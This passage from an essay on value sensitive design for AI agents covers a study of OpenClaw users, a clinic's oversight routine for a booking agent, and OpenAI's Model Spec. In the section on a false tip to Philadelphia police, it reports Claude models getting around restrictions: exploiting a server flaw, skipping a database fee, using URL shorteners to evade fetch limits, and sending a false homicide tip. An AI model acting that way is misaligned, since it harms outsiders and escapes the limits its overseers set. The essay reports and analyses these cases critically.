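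1. They searched for the agent's current and earlier names between 31 January and 26 April 2026 and found 1,100,308 posts, nearly all of them comments.
2. A language model kept the 187,479 in which people seemed to describe their own experience of using OpenClaw or trying to.
3. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, picked one passage from each post. It labelled the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the value was met, and any consequence for the writer. This gave 73,797 posts with usable labels.
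4. The researchers dropped 704 posts in which the model had named a value outside their list. That left 73,093.

Their list had 21 values. Twelve came from the VSD list of thirteen, and the researchers added nine after reading a separate sample of 50 posts:

- **Whether the agent works:** dependability and repairability.
- **What it uses up:** affordability and resource stewardship, which means using computing power in proportion to the task.
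- **What it can reach:** security, data sovereignty (authority over one's own data) and contextual integrity (information stays in the setting where it belongs).
- **Whether people can oversee it:** transparency and meaningful human control.

The nine added values accounted for 60% of the posts. Autonomy, from the original list, was the most common value at 19.9%, followed by dependability at 19.8% and affordability at 14%.

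This supports the criticism by Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche that a ready-made list can hide what people care about. However, the 60% doesn't measure how much a team using only the old list would have missed, because the model had to give each post a single value. Without "dependability", it would probably have put many of those posts under "trust". The team would still have seen the complaints, but under a heading that suggests a different remedy.

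### Were the values met?

The model labelled a value as met if the writer described it as supported, and as unmet if the writer described it as undermined or threatened, or asked for something the agent did not provide. Of all posts, 54.6% had a value labelled as met. Ma and colleagues sorted the 21 values into six groups, and the results differed widely between groups.

| Group of values | What it concerns | Met | Expected | Difference in points |
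|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's goals and state of mind while the agent works | 77.3% | 60.3% | +17.0 |
| Reviewability | Whether users can see, approve and answer for what it does | 53.9% | 60.4% | −6.5 |
| Affordable operation | The money and resources it consumes | 47.9% | 44.4% | +3.5 |
| Dependable operation | Whether it keeps working and users can repair it | 46.9% | 56.7% | −9.8 |
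| Bounded reach | What it may access, and who controls that | 44.4% | 55.2% | −10.8 |
| Equitable access | Who can use it at all | 42.8% | 51.6% | −8.8 |

The "expected" column corrects for which parts of the agent people were writing about. Ma and colleagues distinguished 18 parts. Planning had the best results, with a met value in 81.3% of posts, and resource accounting (what a task uses up and costs) had the worst, at 35.3%. A group of values could therefore do badly just because most of its posts were about a troublesome part of the agent.

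The researchers calculated each group's expected rate by multiplying the share of its posts that concerned each aspect by that aspect's met rate across all posts, then adding the results. For affordable operation, 54.4% of posts concerned resource accounting, which had a met rate of 35.3% across all posts and so contributes 19.2 points. The remaining posts concerned aspects with an average met rate of about 55%, which adds another 25.2 points. The expected rate is therefore 44.4%, and the actual rate was 3.5 points higher. For autonomous operation, the expected rate is 60.3%, and the actual rate of 77.3% was 17 points higher.

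Ma and colleagues conclude that affordability did badly because of resource accounting and not because of the values themselves, but the data can't really show this. The affordability group contained 96.1% of all posts about resource accounting, so the correction mostly compares that group with itself. The result for autonomy is firmer because its most common subject, the underlying language model, was one that people also discussed often in connection with dependability.

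People who praised OpenClaw's autonomy in their posts often wrote that it had given them time back, and less often that it did the work better than they could. Complaints about money were usually about spending the user had not noticed. One person found that the agent was checking 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled, and that they were being charged for each check. People who wrote about risk mostly described access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered.

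Supervising the agent was a burden whatever people cared about. A value was met in only 29.4% of posts about the effort of watching and checking the agent, compared with 67.7% of posts about whether it got the task done. The share for supervision posts was below half in all six groups.

Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of supervision: gates, records and requests. A gate is a limit that the user sets once, such as a rule that a person must approve every message before it goes out. A record lets the user check the work afterwards. A request interrupts the task until someone answers it. People were mostly content with gates and records, but they resented being asked again about something they had already approved, and they resented requests that appeared on a screen nobody was watching.

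### How far the numbers can be trusted

The percentages are shares of posts, not people. Ma and colleagues could not tell which posts came from the same person, so someone who complained fifty times counts fifty times. The people posting were also early adopters who like to discuss software on Reddit.

Six people checked the language model's labels on 400 posts. They could see each label before deciding, and the researchers counted any box left empty as agreement. The model's choice of value matched theirs 94.3% of the time, but this figure is probably too high. The match was only 0.635 out of 1 on a score that weights rare and common values equally. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the broad finding that people cared about dependability and cost. The counts for rare values, four of which had fewer than 250 posts each, are much less reliable.

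The most serious limit for a stakeholder analysis is that the data come only from users. The first screening step removed second-hand observations, and the researchers defined several values from the user's point of view. Privacy, for instance, covers what the agent may read about its user and pass on. One person in the study was getting the agent a phone number and a debit card, and another had it write to other websites to offer them articles. The data do not include the people who would answer the agent's calls or read its offers.

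Ma and colleagues also left courtesy, one of the thirteen VSD values, out of their study because it concerns politeness between people and not how users delegate work. That is reasonable from a user's position, since few people mind whether their own software is polite to them. But courtesy is relevant when an agent writes to other people on someone's behalf, because those messages are part of how people treat each other.

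The people who receive an agent's messages would probably have kept courtesy on the list. The iLands agents that emailed strangers to beg for money could be a nuisance without revealing a secret or telling a lie. One OpenClaw user complained that the agent messaged him after every task, even when it had found nothing new, and the researchers used this as an example of lost calmness. A stranger who received the same messages might well call them rude, because she had never asked for them.

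Recipients might care far more about accuracy, or about knowing that an AI wrote to them, and courtesy might turn out to be rare. But the researchers kept other rare values, so rarity would not have been a reason to drop courtesy. They could check what recipients care about by searching the roughly 900,000 posts that the first step removed for people who had received messages from an AI.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

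Companies that run agents can sometimes find harm to outsiders in their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes things its Claude models did on real websites and servers that nobody had intended. These happened while the company was testing the models or using them internally, so the people affected had even less to do with the product than a customer's correspondents would. They included:

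- **A university:** Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on its server.
- **A state agency:** Claude searched its database without paying the fee.
- **The operator of da.gd, a service that shortens web addresses:** Claude used such services to get around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.
- **The Philadelphia police:** Claude sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder.

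The first two descriptions come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations, partly at their request.

Fortune reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a police department's site for unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude submitted a tip through the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

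According to the CBS News article *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, which was 81 days later. The police only then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, so it probably wasted no detective's time. The police statement mentioned victims, grieving families and investigators. A stakeholder table would also need a row for anyone a more convincing tip might have accused.

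According to Rijo, most of the cases came to light through a review that Anthropic began in July. The company started with transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, then widened the review to other tests in which Claude could reach the internet, looking first for severe incidents and then for milder ones. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If so, Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of finding the tip, and most of the delay arose because it had not checked the relevant transcripts sooner.

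Anthropic calls the real-world impact of these cases minimal. That fits what the police found, but the company did not publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had read, so nobody outside the company can work out how often Claude behaves this way. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm that new monitoring tools catch this behaviour reliably.

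The police did not know until October that an AI had sent the tip, so they could not have complained about it before then, even with a better complaints procedure. Only someone with access to Claude's transcripts could have traced the tip to its source. But outsiders do sometimes notice, as when the operator of da.gd contacted Anthropic. A company that runs an agent therefore needs to read its records and make complaining easy.

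### A routine for the clinic

Suppose version D passes its second round of ratings and the clinic puts it into use. D is supposed to leave requests for earlier appointments to a therapist, but so far this is only an instruction. Anthropic found that most of Claude's unintended actions were cases where it could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The owner therefore starts with a gate and has the supplier remove D's permission to move any appointment forward. Requests for an earlier slot now appear in the calendar, which the therapists already have open all day.

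The supplier also records every message, every calendar change and every action the software refused. Someone has to read these records, and the receptionist asks how many conversations are enough. If something goes wrong in 2% of conversations, the chance that 20 random ones are all fine is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%. With 150 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%. The 2% comes from Zhang's programming sessions and could be quite wrong for a clinic's mail, but they use it as a first estimate. They decide to read 150 conversations in the first month and 20 a week after that.

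| How often | Who | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Every morning | Receptionist | Do the night's bookings match the messages behind them? What did the agent do after the software refused an action? |
| Every week | Receptionist and a therapist | In 20 random conversations, did the agent use anything from old emails, or say it had done something that it had not? |
| Every month | Owner | Do patients with the same need wait equally long, whether they phone or write? |
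| Every three months | The student on placement, or a successor | Ten people who got a message without having written first: was it all right or not all right, and why? |

The quarterly calls are for people like Mr Hale, whose daughter wrote for him. The owner also adds courtesy to the row for each group the agent writes to. The owner defines courtesy as sending one reminder per appointment and stopping when someone asks, so that the receptionist can check it.

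Then they set up a way to complain that works for people who are not patients:

- Every message from the agent ends with the owner's name, a phone number and an email address for complaints. The same details are on the website and on a notice in the waiting room.
- The agent cannot read or answer the complaints mailbox. Otherwise, it might take a complaint for a booking request and reply to it.
- Nobody needs a patient number, or has to know whether an AI was involved.
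- The receptionist replies within two working days and reverses the agent's action if she can.
- If the clinic discovers a mistake before the person affected does, it tells that person within the same two days.

The last rule conflicts with the owner's decision not to let people named in old emails know that someone had written about them. She will keep to that decision unless the agent passes on something from those emails, in which case she will tell the person concerned, since the information is no longer secret. These people will probably never get a message from the agent and so never see the phone number, which makes the weekly reading their main protection.

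In the third week, a man who has never been to the clinic phones to complain that he is getting reminders for a patient's hip appointments. The patient mistyped her email address when she registered. The receptionist asks him why he didn't just reply to one of the messages. He says he did so twice, and both times the agent apologised and offered him a more convenient appointment. She corrects the address and phones the patient to tell her what he has seen. The people checking the agent had not yet read any of his conversations with it. Their table lists the groups that the agent is meant to write to but has no row for strangers who get its messages by mistake, so they have to go through the whole table again.

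## What the method cannot settle for AI

The clinic can correct its table whenever something unexpected happens because its agent does one job for one business. Many agents have no fixed job, and a team that deploys one controls only part of its behavior. VSD was already weak at choosing between values and at showing that it improves anything, and AI makes both harder.

### An agent with no fixed job

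Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) point out in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that a VSD project can start from a technology, a context of use or a value. Whichever the starting point, they consider analysing the context crucial, because people in different settings understand the same value differently. But a general-purpose agent has no particular context. In one week it may sort a plumber's invoices, write to someone's ex-husband about the school holidays and apply for thirty jobs in a student's name. Its maker cannot list everyone this work will affect, let alone interview them.

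Even one kind of use can involve very different groups. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, analysed about 38,000 social media posts on using chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health. People with ADHD or autism were strongly positive and often described practical help. Posts about schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were more negative. A language model labelled the posts, and they include only what people chose to publish, so the study can't show how these groups fare in general. But it gives designers reason to doubt that one round of interviews with "mental health users" would be enough.

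The maker can still do part of the analysis by starting from the technology, since each permission an agent can receive affects certain groups of people. If the agent can send email, some people will receive messages they never asked for. If it can spend money, its purchases will affect sellers and perhaps a spouse who shares the account. If it can read a mailbox, it will read what other people wrote in confidence. The maker can study these groups without knowing why any one customer wants the agent, and a business that deploys the agent can add the people specific to its own work.

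When people run an agent for themselves, as OpenClaw's users do, no design team examines their particular use. The software could name the affected groups when its user grants a permission, for instance by warning her that connecting a mailbox exposes her friends' emails. But the team that redesigned Mozilla's cookie controls found that people stop paying attention when they get too many requests for consent, so the software's maker would have to limit these warnings to a few permissions.

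### Who can change what the agent does

VSD's findings are useful only to someone who can act on them. The model's developer trains an AI agent's default behavior, the company that deploys the agent adds instructions, and the user grants permissions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, makes this division explicit. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a set of hard rules that developers and users cannot override, and a larger set of defaults. On 29 October the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't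 cover.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work under the same constraints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged. Rules at the highest level, called "root", can come only from the Spec itself. Below that are user-level principles, which a user can explicitly override, and guidelines, which even an implied wish can override.

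Suppose a hotel chain builds a booking agent on one of these models. Its VSD team learns that guests want to know when they are dealing with an AI, hate being pressed to upgrade and don't want anyone to find out who shares their room. The chain can have the agent say that it is an AI, forbid it to push upgrades and deny it access to companions' names. But the chain can't retrain a model that tends to flatter people, and it can't stop OpenAI from changing a default the chain relies on. In October, for example, OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance. According to Mowshowitz, the new version puts less emphasis on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. A chain that relied on the model's default warmth would do well to write its own instruction.

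The principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions has also changed from a root-level rule to a user-level one. Mowshowitz regrets this, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. The difficulty for a VSD team is that users can waive the principle even though side effects often fall on indirect stakeholders. A developer can partly address this by writing the principle into its own instructions and not letting users switch it off.

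Indirect stakeholders have no rank in this hierarchy. Under the value of care, a model should attend to the circumstances of the people it affects, so it may well treat them decently, but on terms that OpenAI wrote. Even someone who writes to an agent may have no rank. The new Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk from harmful instructions by users or developers, so it matters whether an agent receives a stranger's email as a user's request or as a third party's text. Whoever builds the agent decides that.

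Divided control is an old problem for VSD. The cookie researchers could rebuild Mozilla because its code was open, but they could only criticise Internet Explorer, though their criticism was still useful. A hotel chain has more options than they did. It can choose a different model, bargain with its supplier or further train a model whose weights are public. The last option gives it much more control, but a small business will rarely have the staff for it.

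### Requirements that hold most of the time

The hotel's team might also require that the agent never tell a caller which room a guest is in. In conventional software, programmers can write this as a rule, and apart from bugs the program will apply it every time. Li and colleagues observe that language models instead represent values probabilistically, because they learn them from large amounts of data. Instructing the agent to withhold room numbers makes it more likely to do so, but a caller may still find a way of asking that gets it to reveal one.

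The team then has to estimate a failure rate, and showing that the rate is low takes a lot of evidence. If a team reads *n* random conversations and finds no failure, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, it needs to read about 3,000 without finding a failure. The physiotherapy clinic would need almost three years to do that at the rate it reads its agent's conversations, and it would have to start again each time the supplier changed the model.

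Model makers face the same gap between a written requirement and what a model does. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect its October Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. In their 2021 article on VSD's grand challenges, Friedman and colleagues warn that machine learning can weaken the causal link between designers and the behaviour of what they design, and that software upgrades can change that behaviour quickly.

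A restriction in the ordinary software around the model, like the clinic's block on moving appointments forward, is much more reliable. If the agent has no access to the list of rooms, nobody can trick it into revealing a room number from that list. Software can also limit the agent's spending or how many messages it sends. But tact towards a guest who is cancelling because her husband has died depends on the model's judgement, so this approach can't ensure it.

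### A revision for systems that learn

Umbrello and van de Poel proposed changing VSD to deal with learned behaviour. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection. To prevent bias, the designers leave out ethnicity, and then postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They also check that the training data are representative and do not copy the prejudices of earlier inspectors. The network may still learn a pattern that amounts to a biased rule. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because it arises from how the system learned, and opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it.

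Their first change is to add seven principles from earlier research on "AI for social good", shortened here:

- Make claims about the system that a test could disprove, and release it in small steps.
- Prevent people from gaming the data it relies on.
- Fit its interventions to the person's circumstances, and leave that person options.
- Explain its workings and purpose in terms the person can follow.
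- Protect privacy and obtain consent.
- Remove irrelevant data that could make it unfair.
- Do not let it impose meanings that clash with how people make sense of things.

These principles serve as the norms in a values hierarchy. For example, the value of preventing harm leads to the principle of protecting privacy, which a designer might meet by deleting data automatically after a set time.

The second change separates values to promote from values to respect. The values to promote, such as good health, come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and a design should serve them as far as it can. The values to respect come from a European Union expert group on AI and set limits that a design must stay within. They are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which means that people can understand the system and someone answers for it. A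 hospital's meal-planning agent could promote health by improving everyone's diet, but respect for autonomy would stop it from overruling a patient who wants pudding. Stakeholders' own values are a third source, and they help determine what the other two mean in a particular place.

This distinction settles some conflicts, because a large benefit cannot excuse breaking a limit, but it doesn't help when two limits conflict. For example, the tax office may need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether its network treats ethnic groups differently, but many people would prefer to keep their ethnicity private. Umbrello and van de Poel say that the seven principles are not ranked.

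Their third change is to continue VSD for the whole life of the system. Designers test prototypes on gradually larger groups, as in trials of a new drug, and watch for effects on values after release. If the system misses its aims or harms a value nobody had considered, they redesign it and repeat the process.

This is the most useful of the three changes for an agent, but it requires someone who can both see the problem and fix it. A clinic can read its agent's mail but needs the model's maker to retrain the model, and the maker may never see that mail. Umbrello and van de Poel do not discuss how to divide monitoring between the two. Many of today's agents are easier to monitor than the tax office's network in one respect. Their underlying model changes only when its maker releases a new version, so a deployer who hears about each release knows when to check the agent again.

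The proposal also lacks a real trial. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrated it with Corona Datenspende, a German app from 2020 that collected people's heart rates and sleep patterns to map the spread of COVID-19. They applied their process after the app was built, so the example shows how to sort concerns about a product, but not whether the process would have produced a better one. They also call it a contact tracing app, and several of the risks they discuss, such as people turning off their phones to hide whom they have met, concern apps that trace individuals.

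### Collecting values without ranking them

Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that VSD offers no way to distinguish moral values from people's "mere preferences, wishes, and whims", or to decide which moral values are most important. Albrechtslund had warned in 2007 that unless VSD is tied to an ethical theory, someone could use it to support Nazi values. The claim that some values are universal does not remove this problem, because a team also needs to know what to do when two of them conflict.

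Suppose a care-home resident falls, is unhurt and asks the home's robot not to tell her daughter. VSD would help the robot's designers notice that the resident's autonomy and physical welfare are both at stake, and that the daughter is a stakeholder too. A designer who judges actions by their consequences might have the robot tell the daughter if that would prevent a worse fall. One who starts from duties might have it keep the confidence as long as the resident understands the risk. One who follows care ethics, which puts relationships first, might have it offer to help the resident tell her daughter herself. The designers could collect everyone's values carefully and still have to choose among these three designs.

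Manders-Huits wanted designers to state their ethical goals and name the theory behind them. Jacobs and Huldtgren agreed that VSD needs such a commitment and recommended a mid-level theory, more specific than a general account of right and wrong. The medical ethics principles of respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just are an example.

Several projects have chosen an ethical theory to suit their subject. Van Wynsberghe used care ethics for healthcare robots. Cummings, writing about an imaginary system for controlling weapons, used just war theory, which requires an attack to be proportionate to its aim and to distinguish soldiers from civilians. These choices support the founders' policy of leaving the theory to each project, because care ethics would be poorly suited to weapons. But under that policy a company could also decide what to build and then look for a theory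 that permits it, so a team should name its theory before it knows which design the theory favours.

Friedman and Kahn offered a partial answer in 2003. They distinguished values that people are obliged to respect, such as not deliberately deceiving others, from values that make someone a better person, such as warmth. Designers must attend to the first kind and may attend to the second. Under this rule, a companion app could not lie to seem affectionate. The rule doesn't settle what the care home should do, because keeping the resident's confidence and protecting her from harm could both be obligations.

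A more basic reply is that there may be some values that no theory can rank. Friedman and colleagues mention the idea that values such as liberty and equality can be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. If so, using a theory that always ranked one value above the other would only hide the difficulty. Friedman and colleagues still list as open questions whether VSD needs an ethical theory, who should provide the expertise, and when.

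Friedman and Hendry ask designers for "progress, not perfection". A team doesn't have to settle a philosophical dispute before it fixes a browser that silently accepts every cookie, and waiting for agreement would leave the browser unchanged. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete ethical theory first, but it is weaker in a case like the care home's, because people who disagree about the resident's request will also disagree about which design would be progress.

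Choosing a model can add another ethical outlook to a project. Mowshowitz describes the principles in OpenAI's Spec as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A care home that has adopted care ethics should test how a model responds to a request like the resident's, because the model's training may favour a different outlook.

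### Does using VSD make systems better?

The 2021 article came out of a week-long workshop in Leiden in November 2016, where 41 researchers drew up eight grand challenges for VSD. One was to evaluate the method. The others concerned power, the framing and ranking of values, use by industry, technology policy, emotions, intelligent algorithms and value tensions. Friedman and Hendry had separately proposed fifteen challenges, which included neither evaluation nor intelligent algorithms. But Friedman co-wrote the workshop's text on evaluation, which acknowledges that much remains to be done.

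The cookie project and others showed that designers could work explicitly with values, which many people had denied. The question then became how to do it well and what effect it has. Friedman and colleagues suggest that researchers could test whether stakeholders find the results of VSD more acceptable than those of standard design, or try VSD on projects where standard design has failed. They also want a collection of failed VSD projects, since design researchers usually publish only their successes.

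"Using VSD" can mean very different things. Some projects carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, while others borrow only the stakeholder analysis. Some authors mention VSD only when they review earlier work, and even researchers who work with Friedman's laboratory do not always describe all three investigations. If a project that claims to use VSD goes badly, it is hard to know whether the method failed or the team skipped most of it.

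At least one study, by Davis in 2009, compares a VSD project with one that did not use VSD. The VSD project was CodeCOOP, the system for sharing knowledge at Microsoft, and the other was BlueReach, which had a similar purpose in another organisation. BlueReach's designers worked from research on persuasive technology and treated reputation as a reward, assuming that people would answer questions to look knowledgeable. CodeCOOP's designers also considered how the system might damage a reputation, for example when someone asks a silly question in public. They studied such worries before they built anything, and Microsoft's engineers adopted the system. BlueReach did less well, and its researchers learned only afterwards that people had stayed away for fear of looking foolish.

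The VSD team found the decisive problem early and the other team found it late, as one would expect if VSD works. But the two projects were in different organisations and also differed in their managers, staff and much else, and Davis had trained with VSD's founders. A good interviewer who had never heard of VSD might also have discovered that people don't like to look foolish.

The nearest thing to a controlled test of VSD for AI is a comparison of chatbot prototypes from Sadek's laboratory, and its results favoured the value-sensitive framework. Only users rated the prototypes, so the test does not show whether VSD helps anyone else an AI system affects.

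In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) examined the cards, worksheets and websites that organisations publish to guide AI developers. They started with 63 toolkits and kept the 38 meant for technical staff. Removing those from regulators left 21, of which only six showed signs of recent use, such as a good search ranking or a place on practitioners' lists of resources. The measure is crude, but it suggests that most such toolkits attract little interest after publication, and the same could easily happen to a VSD toolkit.

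The researchers chose two similar toolkits from the six, one by Nokia and one by MIT, and tried them out in four online workshops. The 17 participants were early-career AI researchers, eleven of them master's students. Examples and open-ended questions helped the participants understand values and discuss them with others. The study supports the claim that a well-designed toolkit gets developers thinking about values, but it did not examine any finished AI system, so it does not show that their products improve.

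The participants also matched VSD's values to the cards in Nokia's toolkit, and the researchers found that the values of VSD and of responsible AI largely agree. But Umbrello and van de Poel consider the original thirteen values insufficient for AI and would add explicability, among others. The matching exercise is weak evidence against them, because people given a fixed list of values will usually find one that roughly fits each card, even if a better one is missing from the list.

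### Which promises the clinic can keep

The owner asks the supplier how the clinic's agent works and learns that it runs on an OpenAI model. She goes through her requirements with the supplier and notes who can meet each one.

| Requirement | Who can secure it | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| No appointment moves forward without a therapist | Supplier, by blocking the action | Holds unless the software has a bug |
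| One reminder per appointment | Supplier, with a counter | Holds unless the software has a bug |
| Every message says that an AI wrote it | Supplier, with a fixed line of text | Holds unless the software has a bug |
| The agent stops writing when someone asks | Clinic, with an instruction | Usually holds; needs checking |
| The agent never says it has done something that it has not | OpenAI, through training | Usually holds; the clinic can only check |
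| Nobody changes the model without telling the clinic | Supplier, by contract | Depends on the supplier keeping its word |
| The agent uses nothing from old emails | Clinic, with an instruction | Usually holds; needs checking |

After several hours of checking for leaks from old emails, the receptionist asks the supplier why the agent can read them at all. The supplier says this is the standard setting, and the agent would work well with only the current conversation and the patient's booking history. The owner has the setting changed the same day. The old emails are now as safe from the agent as the appointments are, so the receptionist can stop looking for leaks.

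The owner wants to know whether this work has made the agent better than it would have been otherwise. The manager of the rival clinic, which uses the same supplier, tells her that he set up his agent in an afternoon with the standard settings and has had no complaints. When she asks how people are supposed to complain, he says they can reply to any of the agent's messages.
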